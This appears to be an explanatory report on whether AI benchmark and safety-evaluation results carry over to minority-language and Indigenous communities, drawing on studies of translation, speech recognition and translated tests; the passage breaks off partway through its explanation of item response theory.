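# Do AI Safety and Performance Evaluations Carry Over to Minority-Language and Indigenous Communities?

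## What does it mean for an AI evaluation to carry over to another community?

AI developers test their systems before release, mostly in English and a few other major languages and on data from majority populations. The systems then reach people those tests left out, including speakers of minority languages and members of Indigenous communities. A test result carries over to one of these groups if it is also true for that group. This depends on how the group differs from those the tests covered, and on whether the differences matter for the way the system is being used.

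Suppose a clinic in the Peruvian Amazon is offered a health chatbot that did well on its developer's English tests. Most of the clinic's patients speak Shipibo-Konibo, an Indigenous language with some tens of thousands of speakers. One of them asks whether she can keep drinking a plant remedy while she takes blood pressure tablets. The published score shows how well the chatbot handled English questions about other people's health, but not whether it will understand her question, whether its training data included anything about the plant, or whether it will refer her to a hospital she can reach.

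How closely results in another community must match the original evaluation depends on the claim being made. "The chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly" is false there if the rate drops to 80. "Chatbot A is better than chatbot B" is still true if B's rate drops by the same amount. "The chatbot is safe enough for this clinic" can be false because of one kind of error, such as wrong doses for children, even if the average score hardly changes. The clinic needs to know whether the chatbot is safe enough to use there, and drawing that conclusion from a score requires a reasoned case, which testing specialists call a validity argument.

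### What developers test before release

The most common evaluation tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare systems. HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark, consists of 5,000 patient conversations and over 48,000 expert-written grading criteria. Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, scores 66.7% on HealthBench, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

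A safety evaluation tests whether a system avoids harmful output or behaviour, and it has to check for two opposite errors: helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas. The bare model gave no help with the harm in 94.67% of its responses, compared with 99.53% in the company's own chat product. Anthropic then sent harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects and counted the unjustified refusals, known as over-refusals. The bare model refused none of these requests, and the product refused 0.34%. The first count means little without the second, since a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score for harmlessness. In a clinic, refusing can itself do harm, for instance to a parent who asks what to do after a child has swallowed too many tablets.

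Anthropic ran both sets of requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Its test of general knowledge covered 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, with an average score of 94.0%. Neither the safety test nor the knowledge test included Shipibo-Konibo. In *Multilingual support*, a page of guidance for developers, Anthropic acknowledges that performance varies by language and advises measuring quality in each language that a product supports, which leaves that testing to whoever builds the clinic's chatbot.

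Even for the seven languages, the published table gives one combined safety figure. Such an average can hide poor results in a particular language, as *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper takes harmlessness scores that other researchers had measured in ten languages for older large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), and adds a column for each model's worst language. OpenAI's ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6 against 82.2 for Google's PaLM-2, but in Bengali it scored 62.6 and PaLM-2 scored 78.1. A Bengali speaker who chose the model with the best average would therefore have picked the less safe one. These models are long out of date, but averages can still mislead in this way.

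Tools that diagnose disease or predict risk come with a different vocabulary. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears:

- Of 100 patients who have the disease, the tool flags 90. Its sensitivity is 90%.
- Of 900 patients who do not have it, the tool clears 810. Its specificity is 90%.

If the same tool flags only 70 of 100 sick patients at another hospital, its sensitivity has not carried over. Medical researchers look for such drops through external validation, which means testing a finished system on people or data from outside the setting where its makers developed it.

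Chatbots have no equally settled routine, although some teams come close. *MATRI* (2026) evaluates a maternal health assistant for India with real questions that pregnant Indian patients had sent to an existing service. The paper says the difficulty lies in the final step from a general model's answers, which are plausible and often correct, to answers vetted for a specific population and health system.

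### What can differ: language, people and setting, meaning

A change of language alone can make a system fail. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a comparison from Singapore that nearly isolates this effect. WildGuard, a filter that flags harmful text, had an F1 score of 78.89% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.32% on Tamil. F1 combines how much of the harmful text a filter catches with how often its flags are correct. Both languages were used by the same population on the same platform, so place can hardly explain the gap. WildGuard's developers had evaluated it only in English, which makes the low Tamil score less surprising. Tamil has tens of millions of speakers, and nobody has shown how such a filter performs on a language with thirty thousand.

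The people and setting can change even when the language stays English. In the talk *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, Sitaram gave the example of an Indian police officer whose knees hurt after long hours on foot. A chatbot recommends a Nordic track, foam balance trainers and stretches against wall-mounted bars. A grader with a list of sound exercises might well pass this answer, but the officer cannot use it because the equipment is uncommon in India and police workplaces rarely have such bars.

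The harm can be worse than a useless exercise plan. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on the full chat histories of 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 health conversations. An AI model graded the answers twice, first by themselves and then alongside what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. It rated about one in five conversations as high-risk without the user's history. Adding the history raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were then rated unsafe for the user. For example, advice to fast carries little risk for a healthy adult but can seriously harm someone with an ulcer. No clinician graded the answers, the users were paid crowdworkers, and the study did not look at Indigenous users. Still, the results give good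 reason to think that test questions not tied to a real patient miss a large part of the danger, and that this part will differ between populations.

What an evaluation measures can also change in meaning, which is the easiest change to overlook because the score looks the same. For example, people may differ on what counts as a helpful answer. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), Indian civil-society organisations reported that community health workers tended to prefer concise answers, while patients and their carers favoured longer, more reassuring ones. Anthropic publishes a second HealthBench figure for Claude Fable 5.1, 60%, which includes a penalty for long-windedness that may suit health workers better than patients.

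What counts as harm also changes between communities. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesian languages, has seven categories of harm specific to the country, including supernatural beliefs and misinterpretation of the state philosophy, Pancasila. Mustafa and Wu point out that none of the seven appears in two standard lists that developers apply worldwide. They argue that people express harm through local references and that a list from elsewhere will miss some of them, but they do not conclude that harm is relative to culture.

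Actual failures tend to mix these changes. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that, in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The model may have handled Hausa badly, or its training data may have contained nothing reliable about products sold only there. Asking the same question in English would help distinguish these explanations. If the English answer is right, the problem is probably the language. If it is also wrong, improving the model's Hausa will not fix the problem. For whole tests, item response theory serves a similar purpose, using a statistical model to separate the system's ability from the difficulty of each item.

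### Minority, low-resource and Indigenous

Writers on AI often use these three terms interchangeably. A minority language has fewer speakers than the dominant language of the same country. Catalan is a minority language in Spain, but it has millions of speakers and plenty of digital text. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training and testing AI, however many people speak it. Mustafa and Wu note that researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although about 230 million people speak it natively. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers twelve South Asian languages that are all underrepresented in training data, although together they have over 1.2 billion speakers.

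Mustafa and Wu distinguish a lack of text from a lack of benchmarks and from a lack of the institutions, annotators and money to build them. A language can have a fair amount of training text and still have no safety test.

"Indigenous" describes a people with historical ties to a territory that predate colonisation or the present state. International declarations recognise the collective rights of Indigenous peoples. Those rights affect testing because many Indigenous peoples assert authority over data about themselves, a principle known as Indigenous data sovereignty. Shipibo-Konibo fits all three descriptions because its speakers are an Indigenous people and a small minority in Peru, and the language is nearly absent from digital text. Guaraní doesn't fit all three, since it is an Indigenous language that most Paraguayans speak, including a great many who are not Indigenous.

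The reverse case matters more for testing. Most Māori in New Zealand and most Native Americans in the United States speak mainly English, and many Indigenous people in Latin America speak mainly Spanish or Portuguese. Apart from local ways of speaking, they would use a chatbot in the same language it was tested in. But their health risks, distance from a hospital, history with the health service and view of a good answer may all differ from what the test assumed. Strong results in their everyday language are therefore weaker evidence that the chatbot will serve them well than they seem, and a safety test in Quechua or Navajo would not help a patient who speaks neither.

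### How many languages have a safety test

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of chatbot safety, whose datasets cover 111 languages, or about 1.6% of the world's roughly 7,000. Much of that coverage comes from a single dataset, which spans 107 languages. The reviewers think it highly probable that they missed datasets for low-resource languages, but even if the true number of languages covered were twice as high, about 97% of languages would still have no safety test. A test in a given language may also not suit a clinic, because the most frequent subject is toxicity, meaning insults, hate and abuse, rather than dangerous advice.

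Safety research is also concentrated on English. Yong and colleagues searched papers published from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology. They collected nearly 300 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety" and discarded 28% as off-topic. In the remaining papers, English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, which came second. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Smaller languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many languages at once, which leaves little room to study how harm works in any of them. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in one paper, along with about thirty other languages.

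About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. When a paper doesn't name English, readers can easily mistake a finding about English for one about language models in general.

The survey may understate work outside English, because its search would have missed a study of hate speech in Amharic that used neither search word. On the other hand, according to the survey, these conferences were chosen because they are more linguistically diverse than the big machine-learning ones, where the imbalance is probably worse.

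Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 for safety and 10 for general ability. Nine of the ten ability benchmarks centre on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks do. Researchers have evidently found ways to collect test items in these languages, and have used them mostly to test ability. Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. The safety benchmarks averaged 0.44 for covering dialects and the mixing of languages within a conversation, and 0.81 for using harm categories that come from the community concerned. Only five measured over-refusal systematically.

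These averages are rough. One author scored all the benchmarks, and when a second re-scored twelve of them, the two scores matched in 51% of cases and were within one point in 92%. The counts are more reliable, though the search favoured English-language venues and may have missed regional work.

A newer audit, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), suggests that benchmarks cover many languages but test most of them on only a few kinds of task. It catalogues 51 multilingual benchmarks, most of them not about safety, covering 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task. The 160 low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three, often translation or sorting texts by sentiment. The paper describes safety testing for these languages as effectively nonexistent.

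Companies' own reports do not fill the gap. The same audit found that four of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 included safety results in more than one language. Yong and colleagues had earlier found that five of 24 leading models did, although 20 of the 24 supported many languages. The samples differ, but the later one shows no sign of improvement.

Indigenous languages have the least coverage in all these counts. The audit found no languages from the Oceanic family, which includes Māori, Samoan and Fijian, and only two from the Quechuan family. Mustafa and Wu describe the Indigenous languages of the Americas as largely absent from safety evaluation. Their collection includes AmericasNLI, a benchmark in such languages, but it tests whether a model can tell that one sentence follows from another, rather than safety. For Africa, the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026)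 still focuses on which languages are good candidates for future safety benchmarks. Most of what researchers know about AI outside the major languages therefore comes from languages such as Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, which have millions of speakers each, and hardly anyone has tested whether it applies to Shipibo-Konibo.

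## Do benchmark scores in major languages predict performance in minority and Indigenous languages?

A few research teams have tested language models in Indigenous languages, including Shipibo-Konibo. In most of them, the models did far worse than in English or Spanish. They performed fairly well in some languages with millions of speakers and barely better than guessing in others. Because a model with a given English score can do either, a clinic cannot use that score to predict how well the model will work in a particular Indigenous language.

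### Tests of meaning and translation since 2021

In *AmericasNLI*, Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021) had translators put pairs of sentences into ten Indigenous languages of the Americas. The translators worked from a Spanish version because translators who work from English into these languages are harder to find. A model reads both sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing is right a third of the time.

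XLM-R, a language model trained on text in 100 languages, averaged 74.2% on the same kind of test in 15 major languages. In the ten Indigenous languages it averaged 38.5%, including 40.5% in Shipibo-Konibo. To check whether bad translations caused the drop, the researchers asked an annotator to judge 450 of the pairs in Bribri, a language of Costa Rica with about 7,000 speakers. The annotator agreed with the official answer in 76% of cases, compared with 82% for the English versions and 72% for the Spanish. The model, rather than the translations, therefore accounts for most of the failure in Bribri, but nobody ran the same check in the other nine languages.

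Extra training on ordinary text in each language raised the score for Quechua from 37% to 62% but did not raise it for Bribri. Training on machine-translated examples worked best overall, raising the average to 49.1%. But a model trained in the same way that saw only the second sentence of each pair still scored 44.2%, so much of the improvement seems to have come from wording that gave away the answer.

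The AmericasNLP workshop has run translation contests between Spanish and Indigenous languages since 2021. Its main measure, chrF++, rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one in short sequences of letters and words. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2024 Shared Task on Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, de Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports that six teams made 157 submissions and still found the previous year's systems hard to beat. The next contest covered 13 languages. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks on Machine Translation* (2025) reports that the organisers' own baseline beat every entry in all but one language in each direction. De Gibert, Pugh and colleagues, who wrote it, concluded that translation into Indigenous languages had plateaued with the data available.

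The best translation scores into these Indigenous languages ranged from 12.8 for Otomí to 36.8 for Awajún. For Shipibo-Konibo, the best score was 25.8 into the language and 47.8 out of it. Scores in different target languages are only roughly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that a system could translate a patient's question much better than it could translate the answer back. The official ranking left out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. These models probably would not have done much better, since one team's entry built on GPT-4o-mini averaged 18.8 into the Indigenous languages, below the 22.0 of the same team's open system.

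In 2026 the contest switched to writing captions in five languages for pictures of Indigenous life. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* (Bui, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as largely unsolved. The best captions were understandable but lacked detail and, above all, cultural understanding.

The winning entry also shows that a score can fail to carry over within a single language. In *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*, Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026) report that their system scored 48.2 in Guaraní on the 50 practice images, about twice its score of 23.1 on the 101 test images. During practice, the prompt included up to 49 of the practice set's own captions, which the team warns can inflate a score. It also included machine-generated examples, and the practice score was only about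 21 without them. In the other four languages, the practice and test scores were much closer.

### How much do newer chatbots understand?

In *Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas*, Vasselli, Martínez Peguero and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in 13 languages. The simplest task was to name the language a sentence was written in. With no options to choose from, GPT-4.1 recognised Spanish 100% of the time, Quechua 97%, Shipibo-Konibo 13% and Bribri 0%.

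A second task measured understanding. The researchers removed one word from a Spanish sentence and offered four possible replacements. They excluded sentences that a small model could complete unaided. They then added the full sentence in an Indigenous language. A model that understands the Indigenous sentence can find the missing word in it, so its accuracy should rise. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose in eight of the languages, with speaker numbers from de Gibert and colleagues.

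| Language | Speakers | Has a Wikipedia | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 7.2 million | yes | 45 | 34 | 36 |
| Guaraní | 6.5 million | yes | 42 | 40 | 23 |
| Aymara | 1.7 million | yes | 31 | 22 | 3 |
| Nahuatl | 1.6 million | yes | 39 | 26 | 29 |
| Wayuunaiki | 420,000 | yes | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Asháninka | 74,500 | no | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 26,000 | no | 11 | 8 | 11 |
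| Bribri | 7,000 | no | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The large gains are all in languages with more than a million speakers, so even among Indigenous languages, a result for Quechua does not carry over to Shipibo-Konibo. Gemini identified Wayuunaiki correctly 97% of the time but got little help from sentences in the language, so a chatbot that recognises a patient's language may still not understand what she says.

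A third task, on grammar, covered only Nahuatl and Bribri. Gemini correctly identified features such as tense in 66% of Nahuatl cases, compared with 27% expected from guessing. In Bribri, no model scored above 29%, against 22% for guessing.

The best evidence for the Arctic and the Pacific comes from a Microsoft paper, *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026). The researchers commissioned human translations of Global MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into Māori, Chichewa and Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all did well in English but lost more than half of their accuracy in Inuktitut. For example, a model that scored 90% in English would score less than 45% in Inuktitut, on a test where random guessing scores 25%.

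When the researchers first translated the Inuktitut questions into English with a purpose-built system, accuracy rose by 14.6 points for GPT-4o and 11.5 for GPT-5. The models had therefore failed some questions because of the language, not because they lacked the knowledge to answer. For a clinic, the quality of the translation system may matter more than the model's own score. But the test was multiple-choice, so it did not measure translation of answers back into Inuktitut, which is harder than translation into English.

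### Speech recognition

Many small languages are mostly spoken, and a patient may prefer talking to typing. A voice system first has to turn her speech into text, and any transcription mistake reaches the chatbot as part of her question.

Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of words the system replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If a nurse says "take one tablet every morning after food" and the system writes "take nine tablet every morning food", it has replaced one word and left out another, so the error rate is two in seven, or 29%. The rate would be the same if the system had instead left out "every" and got "food" wrong, but the patient would not be at risk of an overdose.

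Word error rates are also hard to compare between languages. A single Inuktitut word can express what takes a whole sentence in English, so one wrong ending can make the equivalent of an English sentence count as wrong. Developers therefore often report a character error rate, which counts letters instead of words and is usually lower. If a system gets 10% of letters wrong, the errors are random, and words average eight letters, only about 43% of words will be fully correct (0.9⁸). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is higher, but a transcript with a low character error rate can still contain many wrong words.

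Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, is a family of open speech recognisers for more than 1,600 languages. A language counts as supported if the system accepts speech in it and produces text, however inaccurate. Meta reports a character error rate below 10% in 78% of the languages, which leaves roughly 350 with higher error rates. A health service would need the error rate for its own language, measured on the kind of speech it will hear, because recordings of people reading aloud in a quiet room are a poor guide to how well the system will transcribe a phone call from a sick person. Zamir and colleagues see Omnilingual ASR as a promising front end for chatbots in small languages, but they name noise, several people talking and switches between languages as problems still to solve.

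Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, took the opposite approach and built a speech recogniser for te reo Māori from recordings its own community contributed, under rules the community set. Its reported accuracy is about 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori with English. The second figure may be more useful, because many Māori speakers switch between the two languages in conversation. General recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper also list Māori among their languages. The published figures don't show which system is best for a Māori patient, because they are based on different recordings and measures. A fair comparison would test all three systems on the same Māori recordings.

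Some Indigenous languages have no speech recogniser, so there is no speech-recognition performance to predict yet. SIMBig's *Call for Participation*, for a speech-recognition contest held in Peru in 2026, includes a track for such languages in South America. Entrants supply at least half an hour of their own test recordings. Two or three people could record that much, so a good result might not hold for older speakers or for nearby communities.

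### Why models do worse in these languages

The main cause is a shortage of text. Zamir and colleagues sort languages by the number of words in a large cleaned collection of web pages. They class languages with more than 100 billion words as high-resource and those with 5 million or fewer, about as much as fifty novels, as extremely low-resource. They think it isn't currently feasible to teach a model an extremely low-resource language directly. Inuktitut is in this group, and Māori is in the one above. Icelandic has few speakers but far more text than Saraiki, which millions of people speak in Pakistan.

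Other tests show the same pattern. The five languages that Vasselli and colleagues found easiest for models to recognise are exactly the five with their own Wikipedia, though the Wayuunaiki one has only 695 articles. A Wikipedia may help directly by labelling the language of every page, or it may only indicate that the language has other text online. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) covers more than 2,600 languages and finds that what models know about a language's grammar depends strongly on its digital resources. Knowing facts about a language is different from being able to use it, but models seem to be weak at both in the same languages.

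An experiment with Chichewa, spoken by millions in and around Malawi, gives an idea of how much text matters. A small version of Google's open model Gemma-3 averaged 65.2 on English benchmarks and 40.0 on Chichewa ones. Zamir and colleagues then gave it more training:

- Raw Chichewa text from the web raised the Chichewa average to 48.8.
- The same text, cleaned and rewritten by another model, raised it to 49.4.
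- Adding English text and machine-translated Chichewa took it to 51.8.

More text therefore helped far more than cleaner text. The gain from the last step may be overstated, because the same commercial translator produced both the extra training text and most of the test questions. A model could score higher by learning that translator's style, which is one of several problems with translated tests.

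Poor-quality training text may be a bigger problem in languages smaller than Chichewa. Web pages in small languages are often unedited machine translations, so a model trained on them can learn the translation system's mistakes. Pages can also be labelled as the wrong language. When GPT-4.1 had to choose among 14 languages, it labelled 79% of Bribri sentences as Otomí, a language of central Mexico. If the software that sorts web pages makes similar mistakes, some of the little text labelled as one language will actually be in another, and rewriting it more neatly will not correct the label.

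Another cause is how language models split text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A model's list of tokens reflects the text it was trained on, so common English words are usually one token each, while a word from a rare language breaks into several. In Zamir and colleagues' training data, about 350,000 practice conversations took 187 million tokens in English, 250 million in Chichewa and 281 million in Māori. A Māori speaker would therefore pay for about 50% more tokens than an English speaker to have the same conversation, and would wait longer for the answers. Most Māori words are fairly short, so long words cannot be the whole explanation.

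Long words add to the difficulty in other languages. Inuktitut speakers can say "I can't hear very well" in one word, *tusaatsiarunnanngittualuujunga*, by adding a string of endings to a root. Quechua, Nahuatl and Shipibo-Konibo also build words from many parts. Speakers constantly produce words that are not in the training text, and a model can understand them only if it has learned how the parts combine.

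The little text available in these languages is split among different spellings and dialects. People have been writing Bribri for only about 40 years, in several spelling systems. Even writers who use the same system may encode its accents differently, and a computer treats the variants as different words. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) shows that standardizing Quechua spelling improves translation, but warns that the rules may not suit other varieties of Quechua.

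Differences between dialects also limit what a published score measures. AmericasNLI's Otomí items are in a variety from the state of Tlaxcala, for which Ebrahimi and colleagues counted fewer than 100 speakers. Otomí has nine varieties and about 300,000 speakers, so a score labelled "Otomí" measures performance in a variety that very few of them speak. In the 2025 translation contest, the Nahuatl training text included colonial-era documents, while the test used present-day Nahuatl from the Huasteca region. A low score on such a test reflects both the model's weakness in Nahuatl and the difference between the two forms.

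Subject matter has a similar effect. Most of the human-translated text for Inuktitut comes from debates in Nunavut's legislature. Microsoft's commercial translator scored 52 on chrF++ when translating those debates into English and 43 when translating children's books. Nobody has published a score for conversations between patients and nurses.

### Is the gap closing as models grow?

There is a good case that benchmark scores in major languages predict performance in minority and Indigenous languages. Larger models can apply what they learned in one language to another, so they need less text in each. Claude Fable 5.1 averages 94% across 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, which were difficult for every model a few years ago.

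Zamir and colleagues tested three sizes of the open model Gemma-3, which shows the effect of size on its own. The versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored 35%, 44% and 55% on the human-translated knowledge test in Māori, and 45%, 55% and 63% in Chichewa. Translation into Inuktitut also improved with newer models, from a chrF++ score of 12.8 for GPT-4o to 24.5 for GPT-5.

But laboratories' published results do not cover the languages where the problem is worst. Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa each have more than ten million speakers. MMMLU, OpenAI's multilingual test, has 14 languages, the least resourced of which are Swahili and Yoruba. In January 2026, Zamir and colleagues found Māori in only two standard benchmarks, one for translation and one for reading. A rising average over 42 languages therefore shows that the gap is closing for the larger low-resource languages, but not whether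 a language with thirty thousand speakers is catching up or falling further behind.

In Inuktitut, GPT-5 nearly doubled GPT-4o's translation score, but Microsoft's existing commercial translator scored 43.5 on the same material, and GPT-5 still lost more than half of its accuracy on the knowledge test. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and today's models are much stronger in general and may well do better in Inuktitut. Laboratories could check this at little expense, because the Māori and Inuktitut versions of the knowledge test are public.

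### Does the best model in English stay the best?

Someone choosing a chatbot for a clinic may care more about which of two systems is better than about their exact scores. The evidence suggests English rankings carry over only roughly. In Vasselli and colleagues' tests, large commercial models generally beat small open ones wherever any model did well, and within the Gemma-3 family the bigger model always did better on the knowledge test. A model that is very weak in English is therefore unlikely to be a good choice for Quechua.

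Among strong models, or models from different companies, the ranking in English differs from the ranking in minority and Indigenous languages. GPT-4.1 is clearly better in English than GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. But when Dhawan and colleagues used both to translate picture captions into Guaraní, GPT-4.1 scored 23.5 and GPT-4o-mini 23.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another model built for speed and low cost, scored 32.1 without any of the practice captions that inflated the team's later results. A buyer who chose GPT-4.1 for its English scores would have paid more without getting better Guaraní translations.

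Models can also rank differently from one Indigenous language to the next. DeepSeek-V3 correctly identified Awajún in 40% of cases and GPT-4.1 in none, but for Shipibo-Konibo, also spoken in the Peruvian Amazon, DeepSeek-V3 was correct in 1% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13%. On the knowledge test in Māori, the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-3 scored 45% and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 scored 44%. In Chichewa, Qwen-3 scored 38% and Gemma-3 scored 55%. The most likely reason is that companies differ in how much text they collect in each language, which cannot be inferred from an English score.

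GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model, seems an even more striking case because it is much stronger in English than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 but scored only 35% in Māori. This result needs some caution because GPT-OSS scored 22% on a reading test in the same study, below the 25% expected from guessing. Even a model that reads badly should match chance, so the scoring method may not have suited it.

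None of these teams set out to compare rankings, and each test included few models. Many languages have no scores to rank. None of the scores above covers Cherokee or a Sámi language. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking of 50 models, covers Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. By February 2025 researchers had donated tests in eleven Indigenous languages, including Shipibo-Konibo, but the organisers had not yet run any model on them.

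Newer tests cover some very small languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) uses a grammar benchmark in 101 languages, including Apurinã and Borôro from Brazil. The researchers could not fully translate the one-line prompt "The following is a sentence in [Language]." into 14 of these languages, some of which are ancient. A health test in such a language would require someone to write hundreds of questions.

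## Does a translated test still measure the same thing?

The quickest way to test a chatbot in another language is to translate an English benchmark, because nobody has to write new questions. The scores look comparable because every language gets the same questions, but translation often makes questions harder or easier. Translated tests still rank models fairly well, but they are less reliable for measuring how well a model works in a particular language. They also leave out any local subject missing from the English test.

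### Errors, clues and foreign content

Multilingual GSM (MGSM) is a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. On the original version, GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 80% in French. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, traced nearly all of this gap to the test rather than to GPT-5's ability to do mathematics in French.

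Translation had changed the meaning of some problems. A question about how many girls were not in the scouts became, in German, a question about how many were. The scoring software also misread numbers such as 2.000, which French speakers may write for two thousand, as 2. Reading French numbers correctly raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the faulty problems raised it by another 8.4. The corrections also raised its English score slightly, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three problems, between the two languages.

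After the corrections, the strongest models had almost no gap left in any language, but some weaker models still had gaps. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, solved 99.6% of the problems in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

This method misses errors that make a problem easier, because the team mainly looked at problems that most strong models had failed. It also works only in languages that models already handle well, because the team had Google's Gemini retranslate those problems until models could solve them. A model that is weak in Shipibo-Konibo will fail a problem whether the translation is good or bad, so speakers would have to find the errors themselves.

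A translation can also give away the answer. In the WinoGrande test, a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two nouns. If the translated sentence has a feminine adjective and only one of the nouns is feminine, the model can choose correctly from the grammar alone. *Recovered in Translation* (2026), which compares ways of translating benchmarks automatically, found such clues in existing translations. Clumsy translation can instead lower scores. In *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), a test of following instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1% higher in Yoruba on a localised version than on a machine-translated one. A score on a translated test can therefore be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

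Even a flawless translation keeps the content of the English test. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, is one of the benchmarks developers translate most often. Bhatia and Vashistha point out in *Can the bot really ‘speak your language’?* (2026) that MMLU in Bengali still has a question about the First Amendment to the US constitution but none about Article 19 of the Indian constitution, which protects free speech for Bengali speakers in India.

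For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 2,850 of the English questions. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. Of the questions requiring regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Indigenous cultures accounted for 0.7% of the culture labels. The rankings of 14 models changed more on the culturally sensitive questions than on the neutral ones.

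Every question on clinical knowledge in the sample was culturally neutral, but a set of neutral questions can still omit what a clinic's patients want to know, such as whether a local plant remedy is safe to take with their tablets.

### When is a translated test good enough?

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compares machine-translated MMLU with tests originally written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. It ranks 29 models on each test and measures how well the rankings agree using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Translated MMLU agreed closely (0.89) with a collection of Swedish university entrance and professional exams, including those for doctors and pharmacists, and the same five models came top on both. Its agreement with a test of facts about Sweden was only 0.51.

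Strong models do well on almost any test, so high agreement between translated and native scores is weak evidence that the tests measure the same thing. The researchers checked whether the translated score helped predict the native one after accounting for a model's size and its reading score in the language. It did for the Swedish exams, but it made no statistically significant difference for the test of facts about Sweden. That test was the only one with open-ended answers, so the format may explain part of the result. But the translated score also added little for the Danish citizenship test, which is multiple-choice and almost entirely about Denmark.

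Another way to judge a test is to check whether its results match users' opinions. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. A test built from real Chinese exams had a correlation of 0.68 with the votes, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for MMLU translated into Chinese. But MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems, reached 0.86, so a translated test can also match users' judgement.

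*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that rankings on multilingual benchmarks diverged from users' preferences, and suggests that the benchmarks may track reasoning and knowledge more than command of a language. If so, a model that had improved only at reasoning would appear to have improved at Swahili.

Rankings of models nevertheless seem fairly robust to the choice of questions. *Cultivar* (2026), a translation test with locally oriented texts, ranked 32 models almost exactly as the standard FLORES test did. Scores for individual languages are more sensitive to the choice. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers wrote 500 questions on local topics in each of 31 languages, and translators put the English questions into the other 30. Switching between local and translated questions did not change the ranking of 11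 models, but it changed some models' scores in individual languages by up to 22 points and changed which languages seemed hardest. Translated questions could therefore be adequate for choosing between models, but they could badly mislead a developer deciding which language needs more work.

### How item response theory separates ability from difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), long used in school and psychological testing, helps to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or hard questions. A common version gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

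P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability in the language of the test.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
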